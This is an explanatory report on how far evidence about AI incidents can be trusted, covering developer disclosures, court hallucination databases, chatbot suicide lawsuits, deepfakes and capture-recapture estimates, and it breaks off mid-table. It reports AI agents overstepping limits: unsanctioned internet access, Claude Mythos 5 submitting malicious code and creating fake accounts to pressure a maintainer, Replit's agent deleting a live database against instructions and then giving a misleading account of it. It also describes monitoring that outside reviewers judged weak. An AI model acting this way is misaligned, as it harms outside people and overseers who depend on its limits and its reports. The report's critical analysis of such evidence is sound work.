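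Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but the result depends on a Claude model recognising misconduct by other Claude models, and no outsider has repeated the search. The fourth incident had come to light because METR was about to look. The company's earlier statement about three incidents was accurate within its scope, but it could easily have led readers to think that the company had checked everything.

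Google has published much less. Raftari found no technical report on the Gemini case, only statements to the press. During tests in May by the security company Irregular, Gemini guessed a password in one case and used exposed login details in the other two. Google said that the model stopped in all three cases, and reportedly made no announcement at the time because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage. Google confirmed the intrusions against its own interest, but only its own statements support the claims that Gemini stopped and did no damage.

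Raftari grades evidence in three levels and puts statements by the companies involved in the top level, alongside reports by regulators. This helps separate original documents from summaries, but it can't show whether a company is admitting something or defending itself.

Some late disclosures are easy to miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the software meant to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic itself reported the gap in August, but in the fourth section of a long risk report, and most of the press led with a different finding. Zvi's commentary on that report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), credits the company with disclosing more than it had to but notes that readers cannot rule out omissions.

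### Two accounts of one test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in July 2026. The developer is usually the only party with the transcripts, but in this case it was not. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet.

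Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, the company's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer did not.

The two counts are compatible. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI listed 19 separate actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If both organisations counted runs in the same way, Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for one. On that assumption, the rate is 8% for all the models together and 21% for Mythos 5. Either figure would be accurate in a headline, but the lower one hides how much the models differed.

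Each organisation had a reason to emphasise the other's part in the incident. Anthropic had built the model, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safety filters in the test. Even so, AISI acknowledged that its design choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour, and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

For AISI's technical study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also went beyond the original transcripts, rebuilding the test as a simulation and running it repeatedly. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The repeated runs are good evidence that the model's stated belief that nobody was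 real does not fully explain the attacks, though a reader with only the original transcript might have accepted that belief as the explanation.

Sharing the transcripts settled what the models did, but the two organisations still disagree about why newer models attacked less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a dispute over whether the newer models had better training or were quicker to recognise a test. The answer matters commercially to Anthropic, because only better training would make the new models safer for customers.

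AISI's wording on harm became firmer over time. In August it said it had "not evidenced any resulting real-world harm", which leaves open the possibility of harm it had not found. In October AISI (2026) wrote that "no real-world harm was caused". Further investigation may justify the change, but a database editor should quote the August wording unless AISI has explained how it ruled out undetected harm.

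### What reviewers saw and readers could not

Outsiders have sometimes seen more than the public but could not publish all of it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated as low the chance of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, a tendency to pursue goals that their developers did not intend. METR received the internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

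The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is direct evidence that selective publication can mislead even when every published sentence is true. Even a careful reader of the public report would have had too much confidence in the monitoring and no way to know it.

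The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's report, so they could not compare it with the underlying logs. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. But even an unused veto can bias the public record, because reviewers may soften a draft in advance. If a company did block a review, readers would never hear of it.

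AI companies have given outside evaluators access on widely varying terms. In an earlier evaluation of an OpenAI model, METR warned that the company could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on private information, and that the public should not treat the work as robust oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) without a right to veto publication. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff roughly the same access to its internal systems as employees have.

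Better access for outside reviewers has not always produced better public evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR was allowed to list what was missing and say whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which they can't learn from most company reports, but they still can't check the reasoning.

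Reviewers with this access have disagreed with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In an earlier review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR criticised Anthropic's use of a survey because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

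So far, outside access has worked best for answering narrow questions about incidents a company had already disclosed, such as what the agents at Hugging Face did and why. It has been much less useful for finding undisclosed incidents or estimating how common they are, because the company usually decides which records reviewers see. Apparently no outside reviewer has had similar access to the accounts behind a threat report. A reviewer could test much of Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage case in a few days by comparing its logs with the records of one or two willing victims, without publishing either.

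## How reliable are reports from users, courts and the press that an AI system caused harm?

Most reports of AI harming ordinary people come from judges, bereaved families, angry customers and newspapers, not from the AI companies. Some are much easier to check than others. Anyone can find out in a few minutes whether a cited court case exists, but years of litigation may not settle whether a chatbot contributed to a death.

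### Invented citations in court filings

In 2023 two New York lawyers suing the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the court challenged them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The evidence is unusually complete, because the filings are public, the cases appear in no law report, and the lawyers admitted using ChatGPT. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that readers can use to check the citations themselves against court records.

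Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting court cases involving AI-invented material in April 2025. His database had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin explains that a court or tribunal must have found or implied that a party relied on such material, so an opponent's accusation is not enough. He makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was used, and describes these as his own judgement call. His rule is still stricter than those of the general incident databases, because a judge has normally examined the material first.

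A judge can establish that a citation is false without knowing where it came from. In a 2023 appeal in Western Australia, the court found that the authorities cited by an unrepresented man were fictitious, but it only guessed at AI's involvement, saying he may have had help, "perhaps" from a program such as ChatGPT. Another early entry, from Brazil, is about a lawyer who attached a fable co-written with ChatGPT to a filing. The court fined the lawyer for bad faith, but the entry mentions no invented precedent.

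Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed a download of the database in October 2026. Of 587 US entries involving lawyers, 321 listed the AI tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified". "Implied" apparently means that someone inferred AI use from the circumstances, so AI involvement would be an inference in 55% of these entries. "Unidentified" could cover a lawyer who admitted using AI without naming the product.

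It is usually reasonable to infer that a made-up judgment came from AI, since chatbots often invent whole judgments and people seldom do so by accident. But lawyers copied wrong citations from one another long before ChatGPT. A lawyer's denial of AI use isn't conclusive either. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found that the tools named in the database included Grammarly, a writing assistant, and someone who used it to proofread a brief might honestly say that no AI was involved.

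In one British case, a senior prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian's report, in which the newspaper says it "understands" that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search. The false precedent is confirmed, but the claim that it came from AI rests on a source the newspaper did not name.

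The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of British cases, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). He warns that a case's inclusion does not establish that anyone used AI, and tells readers to separate judges' findings from admissions, allegations and possibilities. Other lists are less careful. In December 2026 Newsroom America carried a report that a tracker of documented AI failures had included a Nebraska case in which the lawyer denied using generative AI for the passage in question. The court had not established that AI was responsible.

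All these lists omit false citations that nobody noticed or that a court noticed but never wrote about. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives three counts of US decisions from early June 2026, including those that the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had marked with a warning.

| Source | Federal cases | State cases |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 |
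| Lexis | 673 | 216 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 |

The counts are fairly close for federal courts, but Charlotin has more than twice as many state cases as Westlaw. This gap suggests that state totals depend heavily on who collects them. It doesn't prove that Westlaw missed half of the state cases, because the three sources use somewhat different rules.

The total is also easy to mistake for the number of sanctions against lawyers, as Vaquill warns. Of the 1,492 US entries Vaquill counted, 885 involve people representing themselves, and only 116 of the 587 involving lawyers record a professional sanction. Charlotin himself told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

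### Lawsuits over deaths and mental health crises

In a lawsuit over a death, the public file mostly contains each side's claims, at least until a trial. The best-known example is the lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025.

The transcripts are the strongest evidence. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family quotes a late 2024 conversation in which Adam asked ChatGPT whether he had a mental illness and said the idea of suicide was calming. ChatGPT replied that many people with anxiety find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. The company gave the full transcripts to the court under seal, so outsiders can't judge whether the selection was fair.

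The family also alleges that ChatGPT pulled Adam "deeper into a dark and hopeless place" and drew him away from the people around him. A transcript alone can't prove this, because the allegation is partly about how he would have felt and acted without the chatbot. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. Both sides could be right about the facts, because a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still give dangerous replies in between, and an existing illness may make a person more vulnerable to those replies.

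The court's early rulings made no finding about what caused any death. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy found that 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', were complex and suitable for coordination, and grouped them so that the courts could manage them together. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, published the order and the motion behind it in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and cautioned that the motion was "a partisan presentation".

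Plaintiffs' lawyers often omit such cautions on their websites. Tech Justice Law's page about another of the 12 suits, *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, states that a 17-year-old died "because of the chatbot product's unsafe and manipulative design". A database editor who copied that sentence would record one side's argument as fact.

A court can also let a case proceed without deciding whether the allegations are true. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed her product liability and wrongful death claims to go forward, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. Character.AI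 and Google then agreed to settle, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no jury heard the evidence.

A settlement can change what the parties say in public. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* quotes a joint statement in which Character.AI and a law firm for the plaintiffs praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on safety. Two months earlier, the same firm had called the chatbot defective in a court filing. The company may have improved its product in the meantime, but neither statement is evidence of what caused the boy's death.

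Researchers who turn such cases into data face the same problem. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. They recorded the harm in the Character.AI case as loss of life and the main failure as overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design. They explain that the codes follow the reported outcome and are not causal claims, but someone who downloads only the data will see a death listed beside a design fault without that explanation.

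### Why one death is such weak evidence of cause

Chatbots are so widely used that many people who die by suicide will have used one, whatever its effect. ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly US users in August 2025, about a fifth of the population, according to the plaintiffs' motion in the California cases. Roughly 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect and its users had the same suicide rate as everyone else, nearly 10,000 of those who died would have been weekly users. A person's use of ChatGPT is therefore almost no evidence that it contributed to their death, and a serious case has to depend on what the conversations contained.

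Heavy chatbot use before a death is also ambiguous evidence of harm. Long conversations may have deepened a crisis, but a person in crisis may also use a chatbot more because friends are asleep or a therapist is unavailable. Researchers could compare large groups of similar people with and without access to a chatbot, but the result would not show whether a chatbot contributed to a particular death.

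A civil court needs to find only that the product more likely than not contributed to the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims will depend mainly on causation and the facts of each case. So even a verdict for a family would leave room for substantial doubt about whether the product contributed, and it would apply to only one person.

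The same conversations can also contribute to one harm and not another. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his use of ChatGPT led to suits in both state and federal court. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case is about whether it contributed to his suicide. Juries in the two cases could reasonably give different answers.

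Some allegations are easier to test. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If the transcript contains the schedule and her medical records show that she followed it and died of a seizure, fairly little doubt will remain, though an investigator would still want to know what her doctors had advised.

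Lawsuits can also make better evidence available. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026 a California judge gave OpenAI a few days to hand a man's chat logs to lawyers for his former girlfriend, who had accused him of stalking her. The public may never see the logs, but her lawyers can check the company's account of them.

### Agents that delete data or act alone

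Many reports about AI agents start as a user's post on social media. A claim that an agent deleted data is relatively easy to check, because the company running the agent usually has a log of its commands. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin posted that Replit's coding agent had wiped a live database after he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. That admission, which was against the company's interest, confirmed the deletion.

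The agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence. In screenshots posted by Lemkin, it wrote that it had panicked and that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin later restored it. When a user asks a language model why it did something, the model produces a plausible explanation that may not match what led to the action. News stories that quoted the agent's confession treated it as evidence of why the agent acted.

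Screenshots can also leave out what the user did. Someone who gave an agent permission to delete files and then a vague instruction may choose to post only what the agent did next.

A claim that an AI agent acted alone is harder to establish, because someone has to rule out that a person secretly directed it. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an account that presented itself as an AI agent. The account then published an article attacking him. The article was public, so its existence is not in doubt. An anonymous person later claimed to run the agent and denied telling it to write the attack. That may be true, but that person had an obvious reason to blame the software. Without complete logs, outsiders could not rule out that a person had suggested or edited the article.

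Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had the same weakness on a much larger scale. It became famous for posts in which agents seemed to complain about people or plan to avoid them. The security company Wiz then found that the site had no way to check whether an AI system or a person had written a post. Posts on Moltbook were therefore poor evidence of what agents do without human direction.

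The best-supported claims about agents depend heavily on company admissions. Eight US states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, partly over agents acting against their users' intentions. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states cite OpenAI's statements about the Hugging Face break-in. Those statements are good evidence, but repeating them in a lawsuit doesn't make them stronger.

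### Disputed deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. The best evidence of whether a file is a deepfake usually comes from outside the file. Jiao and colleagues describe a 2023 case in Almendralejo, Spain, in which students used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes. Investigators did not need detection software to establish that the images were false, because they could compare them with the original photographs and question the students who had shared them. In 2024 a juvenile court put 15 of the students on probation.

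The fraud against the engineering company Arup is also well supported. In early 2024 Hong Kong police reported that an employee of an unnamed multinational had transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after a video call with fake versions of senior colleagues. In May Arup confirmed that it was the victim and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. The loss is beyond serious dispute. The deepfakes are also confirmed, but no recording of the call appears to be public, and a defrauded company has some interest in making the deception sound sophisticated.

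In most disputes there is no original photograph and no police investigation, so people turn to detection tools. These are trained on known fakes and often fail on new ones. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of material that circulated online in 2024, openly available detectors scored roughly half as high as on older tests. Compression by social media sites can also remove the traces that detectors rely on. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips would flag 500 out of 10,000 genuine clips as fake.

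When it is hard to tell whether material is AI-generated, people can dismiss genuine material as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend. In a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, the company's lawyers argued in 2023 that recordings of statements attributed to Elon Musk might be deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument, saying it would let any famous person avoid responsibility for recorded statements.

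In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit was AI-generated. Reporters had been at the rally, and many people had filmed the crowd from different positions. These recordings are strong evidence that the crowd was real, because a forger would have had to produce a consistent set of fakes and recruit the witnesses. Reposts of the original photograph would not have added evidence, because they are all copies of one image.

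### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's online summary quoted him describing a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone "killed" its operator when the operator stopped it from attacking some of the sites. After it was trained not to kill the operator, it attacked the communications tower the operator was using.

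The passage spread widely on June 1, and news outlets around the world repeated it. Many correctly reported that nobody had died, but wrote as if the simulation had taken place. An Air Force spokeswoman, Ann Stefanek, denied that the service had run any such simulation. The society then added a correction from Hamilton, who said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, not a test the Air Force had run.

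The original story had looked credible because it came from a named officer with a relevant job, through an established professional society, and it contained specific details. But nobody else claimed to have seen the test, and no report gave its date or the name of the program. An editor who had asked for this information would have had reason to delay publishing the story.

Those who denied the story also had an interest in doing so, since the Air Force would not want to be known for a drone that turned on its operator. But Hamilton's correction embarrassed him, and no document or second witness has since supported his original version. Even if the simulation had been real, most incident databases should have classed it as no more than a hazard, because it harmed nobody.

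### When many reports have one source

Dozens of articles about the drone had the same source, a single paragraph on one website. Suppose such a report is wrong one time in five. If three newspapers investigate separately and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If only one investigates and the other two copy it, the chance is 20%.

Even professional reference works can appear to corroborate each other in this way. Judge Castel attached one of ChatGPT's invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling in the Avianca case. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both copied the decision's full text into their collections and linked the citations in it, some of them to other fake cases. A lawyer who found the text on one service and checked it on the other would have found it there too. Within days the publishers removed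 the searchable text, added warnings and displayed the fake decision as an image.

Lawsuits can be copies of one another too. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October share counsel, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the states' complaints. Those passages should count as one source unless a state has gathered its own evidence, even though a headline about eight states could suggest eight investigations.

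A large number of reports can also hide how much they depend on the company involved. One AI Incident Database record, apparently based on 45 reports, covers a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI disclosed that it had flagged the suspect's violent conversations with ChatGPT and banned the account, but had not told the police. This disclosure is credible mainly because it was damaging to OpenAI. The company also said that the conversations had not shown a credible and imminent threat. But that explanation protects OpenAI, and however many newspapers print it, someone outside the company would have to read the conversations to test it.

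## How many incidents go unreported, and can the counts show a trend?

Unreported incidents leave nothing in the public record to check, so researchers can only estimate their number indirectly.

Mengesha and colleagues describe an incident's route into a database as a funnel with six stages. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, and make a record that survives. That record has to reach a person who reports it, a database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

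Suppose a bank in Portugal uses software that wrongly refuses a customer a loan. She may assume the refusal was fair, or she may blame a clerk. The bank may not keep the data behind the decision. If she complains, it may settle the matter privately. Even if a local newspaper covers her case, a contributor still has to find the article and submit it to an incident database, and an editor has to decide that a refused loan counts as harm.

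The losses at these stages multiply. The table uses invented pass rates to compare her case with one in which a robotaxi injures a pedestrian.

| Stage | Robotaxi injury | Wrongly refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the harm | 100% | 20% |
| Somebody recognises AI's part in it | 95% | 10% |
| A record survives | 100% | 50% |
| Somebody reports it | 90% | 10% |
| A database picks up the report | 90% | 30% |
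| The event fits the definition | 100% | 90% |
| **Share that reaches the database** | **77%** | **0.027%** |

If 100 such injuries and 100,000 such refusals happened in a year, the database would list 77 injuries and 27 refusals. Readers could easily conclude that robotaxi injuries were the more common problem. Most incidents can be lost even when no single stage filters out many of them. If 80% get through each of the six stages, only 26% get through all six.

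Nobody has measured the share of incidents that gets through each stage of reporting, but there is some evidence on individual stages. *Whose Risks Count?* examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported only 33 (1.7%) in their filings. Companies have to disclose only what matters to investors, and they may have acknowledged other incidents elsewhere, so the share they disclosed in any form is probably higher. Still, the low figure suggests that companies seldom volunteer this information.

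### Which harms and countries are missing

Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people to be recorded most often, especially if the victims have money and complain publicly. One example is a US chatbot whose shocking answer spreads on social media until the company comments on it. Bias cases that go to court have a moderate chance of being recorded, as do terrorism-related incidents, which governments may keep quiet. Slow harms spread thinly over many people have the lowest chance. This ranking is the researchers' judgement, but it fits what others have noticed in the records.

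A child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event with a date, so Jiao and colleagues expect such cases to be undercounted. The 1,331 incidents involving children that they studied include no accounts from the children themselves. Each incident reached the databases through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform.

Language affects which incidents are recorded. A journalist has to write about the event, and then a contributor has to come across the article. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named people had sent the AI Incident Database 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors apparently send in articles they happen to read, although some use keyword alerts or translation software. An incident in a country whose press none of them follows is unlikely to be recorded.

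The number of incidents listed for each country depends partly on where editors have searched. A search of Kosovo's press in 2026 produced at least 15 of the 148 incidents added in three months. That is about 10% of the new incidents, from a country with about 0.02% of the world's population. This figure can't be scaled up to the rest of the world, because the search began with an election, when manipulated media are unusually common.

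### Estimating what every list missed

Capture-recapture estimates how many events are missing from every list. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, and then see how many fish in a second catch have marks. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake.

Meurs and colleagues applied the method to their three lists of ransomware attacks on Dutch organisations from 2019 to 2022. For large organisations, the police had files on 48 attacks, leak sites named 19 victims, and 10 attacks were on both lists. The police therefore knew of 10 of the 19 leak-site cases, or 53%. If they knew of the same share of all attacks, the total was

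48 × 19 / 10 ≈ 91.

The two lists contain 57 different attacks, of which 38 are only on the police list, 9 are only on the leak-site list and 10 are on both. Multiplying the two unshared counts and dividing by the shared count (38 × 9 / 10) gives about 34 attacks that would have escaped both lists.

This calculation requires that the lists be independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an attack's chance of being on the other. The response firm's list and the police files are not independent. The firm had 11 large clients, and 10 of them were also in the police files. Using these two lists gives 48 × 11 / 10, or about 53 attacks, fewer than the 57 already on the three lists. Companies that hire professional help probably also tend to call the police, which makes the overlap unusually large and the estimate too small.

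If two lists share twice as many attacks as they would by chance, the true total is twice the estimated total. We can't tell from two lists alone whether this has happened, because they give us three known numbers (attacks on the first list only, on the second only, and on both) and leave four unknown. A third list gives us seven known numbers, one for each combination of lists. That is enough to estimate how strongly each pair of lists is linked, if we assume there is no further link among all three.

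Meurs and colleagues compared six such models, which also took company size into account. Their preferred model linked the police list to the response firm's list but not directly to the leak sites. The resulting estimate was 81 unseen attacks on large organisations, with a 95% confidence interval of 55 to 123. The 57 known attacks bring the estimated total to about 138, so 41% had been observed. The paper's abstract describes this 41% as the share reported to the police, but it includes attacks known only from leak sites. The police had files on 48 attacks, or 35% of the estimated total.

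When the researchers allowed for a link between the police files and the leak sites, their estimate of unseen attacks rose from 81 to 169. The table gives the total from each calculation. The first three totals come from applying the two-list formula to the study's counts.

| Lists used for large organisations | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|
| Police and response firm | 53 |
| Leak sites and response firm | 70 |
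| Police and leak sites | 91 |
| All three, with no police–leak-site link | 138 |
| All three, with a police–leak-site link | 226 |

The data do not settle which of the last two is better, because the two standard measures the researchers used to compare models gave opposite results on whether to include the extra link. The researchers blame the jump to 169 on the small companies in the data, because the estimate returned to 81 when they left those companies out. That explanation is reasonable, but a link is also plausible, since a company that criminals have already named in public has less reason to avoid the police. If the link exists, the estimate of 138 is too low.

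The method failed for small companies. The three lists contained 332 attacks on them, and the six models' estimates of how many attacks were missing from all three lists ranged from 751 to 11,978. Meurs and colleagues rightly call their estimate for this group unreliable.

The paper also compares its results with a national survey of businesses, but the two agree less closely than it suggests. Its estimate implies that a large company had a 1.3% chance of an attack each year, while the survey's average for 2021 and 2022 was 3.2%. The paper states that the survey's results fall within its confidence intervals, but the interval it quotes for large companies, 2.1% to 4.7%, appears to cover only the unseen attacks, and over four years instead of one. Some survey respondents may have counted failed attacks or attacks on their suppliers, which would explain part of the gap. If they didn't, the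 true total was probably well above 138.

### How false claims inflate the estimate

Capture-recapture also assumes that every event on the lists happened. An invented victim will almost never appear in police files, so it makes the leak-site list longer without adding to the overlap. The formula then overestimates how many attacks the police miss.

Eight of the 19 leak-site entries for large organisations appear on neither of the other lists. If five of those eight were false, the two-list estimate would fall from 91 to 48 × 14 / 10, or about 67, and the estimated number of attacks missing from both lists would more than halve, from 34 to 15. Five is realistic because the earlier comparison with the response firm's clients suggested that perhaps a quarter of leak-site entries were false, which would be about five of the 19.

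Failed matches have the same effect. If two leak-site entries were police cases under another company name, the true overlap would be 12, and the estimate would be 76. A researcher therefore has to check the listed events before estimating how many are missing, because errors in the list would otherwise look like missing events.

### Why this is harder for AI incidents

Apparently nobody has published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite medical research that uses the method, but do not apply it themselves. The main obstacle is that the big databases are far from independent. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on largely the same news sources.

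Suppose 10,000 AI incidents happen in a year and the press covers 2,000 of them. Two databases each include 1,000 of those 2,000 at random, so they have about 500 in common. The formula gives 1,000 × 1,000 / 500, or 2,000. That is a good estimate of how many incidents the press covered, but it leaves out the other 8,000, which could not appear in either database. If both databases were also more likely to include prominent stories, they might have 800 in common, and the estimate would drop to 1,250.

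Matching entries across lists is difficult too. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 in the OECD's monitor that were relevant to their question about chatbots and self-harm. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, three individual cases remained. Comparing the raw lists would have left dozens of entries apparently unmatched and made the estimate of missing incidents far too high.

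The method would work better with lists that depend on different people, such as insurance claims, hospital records and developers' own logs. For chatbot responses to people at risk of self-harm, company data already give a rough idea of how many incidents go unreported. OpenAI has published the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning, and test results on how often its models respond badly. Mengesha and colleagues extended these figures to all chatbots and estimated that in about 4 million US conversations in 2025, a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had six individual cases of this kind for that year.

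The 4 million figure depends on a chain of assumptions, including that users of other chatbots behave like ChatGPT users. Most of these conversations probably did not lead to an injury that a journalist could have reported. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the database would contain about one case in 7,000.

### What people say they would report

Another way to estimate how many incidents go unreported is to ask victims whether they reported what happened to them. The result depends heavily on whether the question is about what people did or what they would do. *To report or not to report* (Matthijsse, van't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt, 2025) surveyed Dutch freelancers and owners of small and medium-sized businesses in autumn 2023. It showed a realistic ransom note to 2,496 people who had never had a ransomware attack and asked what they would do. Of these, 92% said they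 would contact the police, but 18% of the 189 people who had experienced an attack had done so.

Eight of the 189 (4%) had made an official report. Most had called a security company or IT provider, and more than a quarter had contacted nobody on the survey's list of organisations. The most common reason for not calling the police was that the victims had solved the problem themselves or with someone else's help. The next most common was that they believed the police would do nothing.

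The gap may overstate how badly people misjudge themselves, because the imaginary attacks were worse than most of the real ones. Half of the scenarios involved a business with no backup of its files, while 90% of the real victims had one. Half included a threat to publish stolen data, which only 15% of the victims had faced. Most victims who gave a figure had lost less than €5,000. People may well be right that they would call the police about a disastrous attack, since most of the victims hadn't had one. But victims with larger losses were not clearly more likely to call, though a survey with only 33 callers could easily miss such a difference.

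Stated intentions to report are a poor basis for estimating the number of attacks. Someone who knew only that 33 people had contacted the police, and assumed that 92% of victims do, would estimate 36 attacks, while the survey found 189.

There seems to be no comparable survey of AI incidents. The reporting rate is probably lower than for ransomware, because ransomware victims get a ransom note, while a wrongly refused loan looks like any other refusal. People who do suspect an AI system may not know whom to tell. Surveys by companies that sell AI security products need particular care, because reporting a large hidden problem can help them sell more. A useful survey would ask what respondents did about a specific event and define an AI incident narrowly enough to exclude an ordinary wrong answer from a chatbot.

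### What a rising count means

The databases are growing quickly. The AI Incident Database had 657 incidents on May 5, 2024, when Agarwal and Nene counted them, and 1,200 on October 13, 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It grew by about 380 incidents a year between those dates. By the end of July 2026 its record numbers had passed 1,600, a rate of about 500 a year since October 2025. The OECD's monitor grew from 14,530 entries around the middle of 2026 to about 19,565 in early December.

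These are rates at which databases add entries. The number of entries equals the number of real events multiplied by the share that gets listed, and the number of real events depends in turn on how much people use AI:

entries = uses × harm per use × share listed.

A rise in any of the three will raise the count. In the invented example below, the count doubles even though each use of the product has become much safer.

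| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 4 billion | × 4 |
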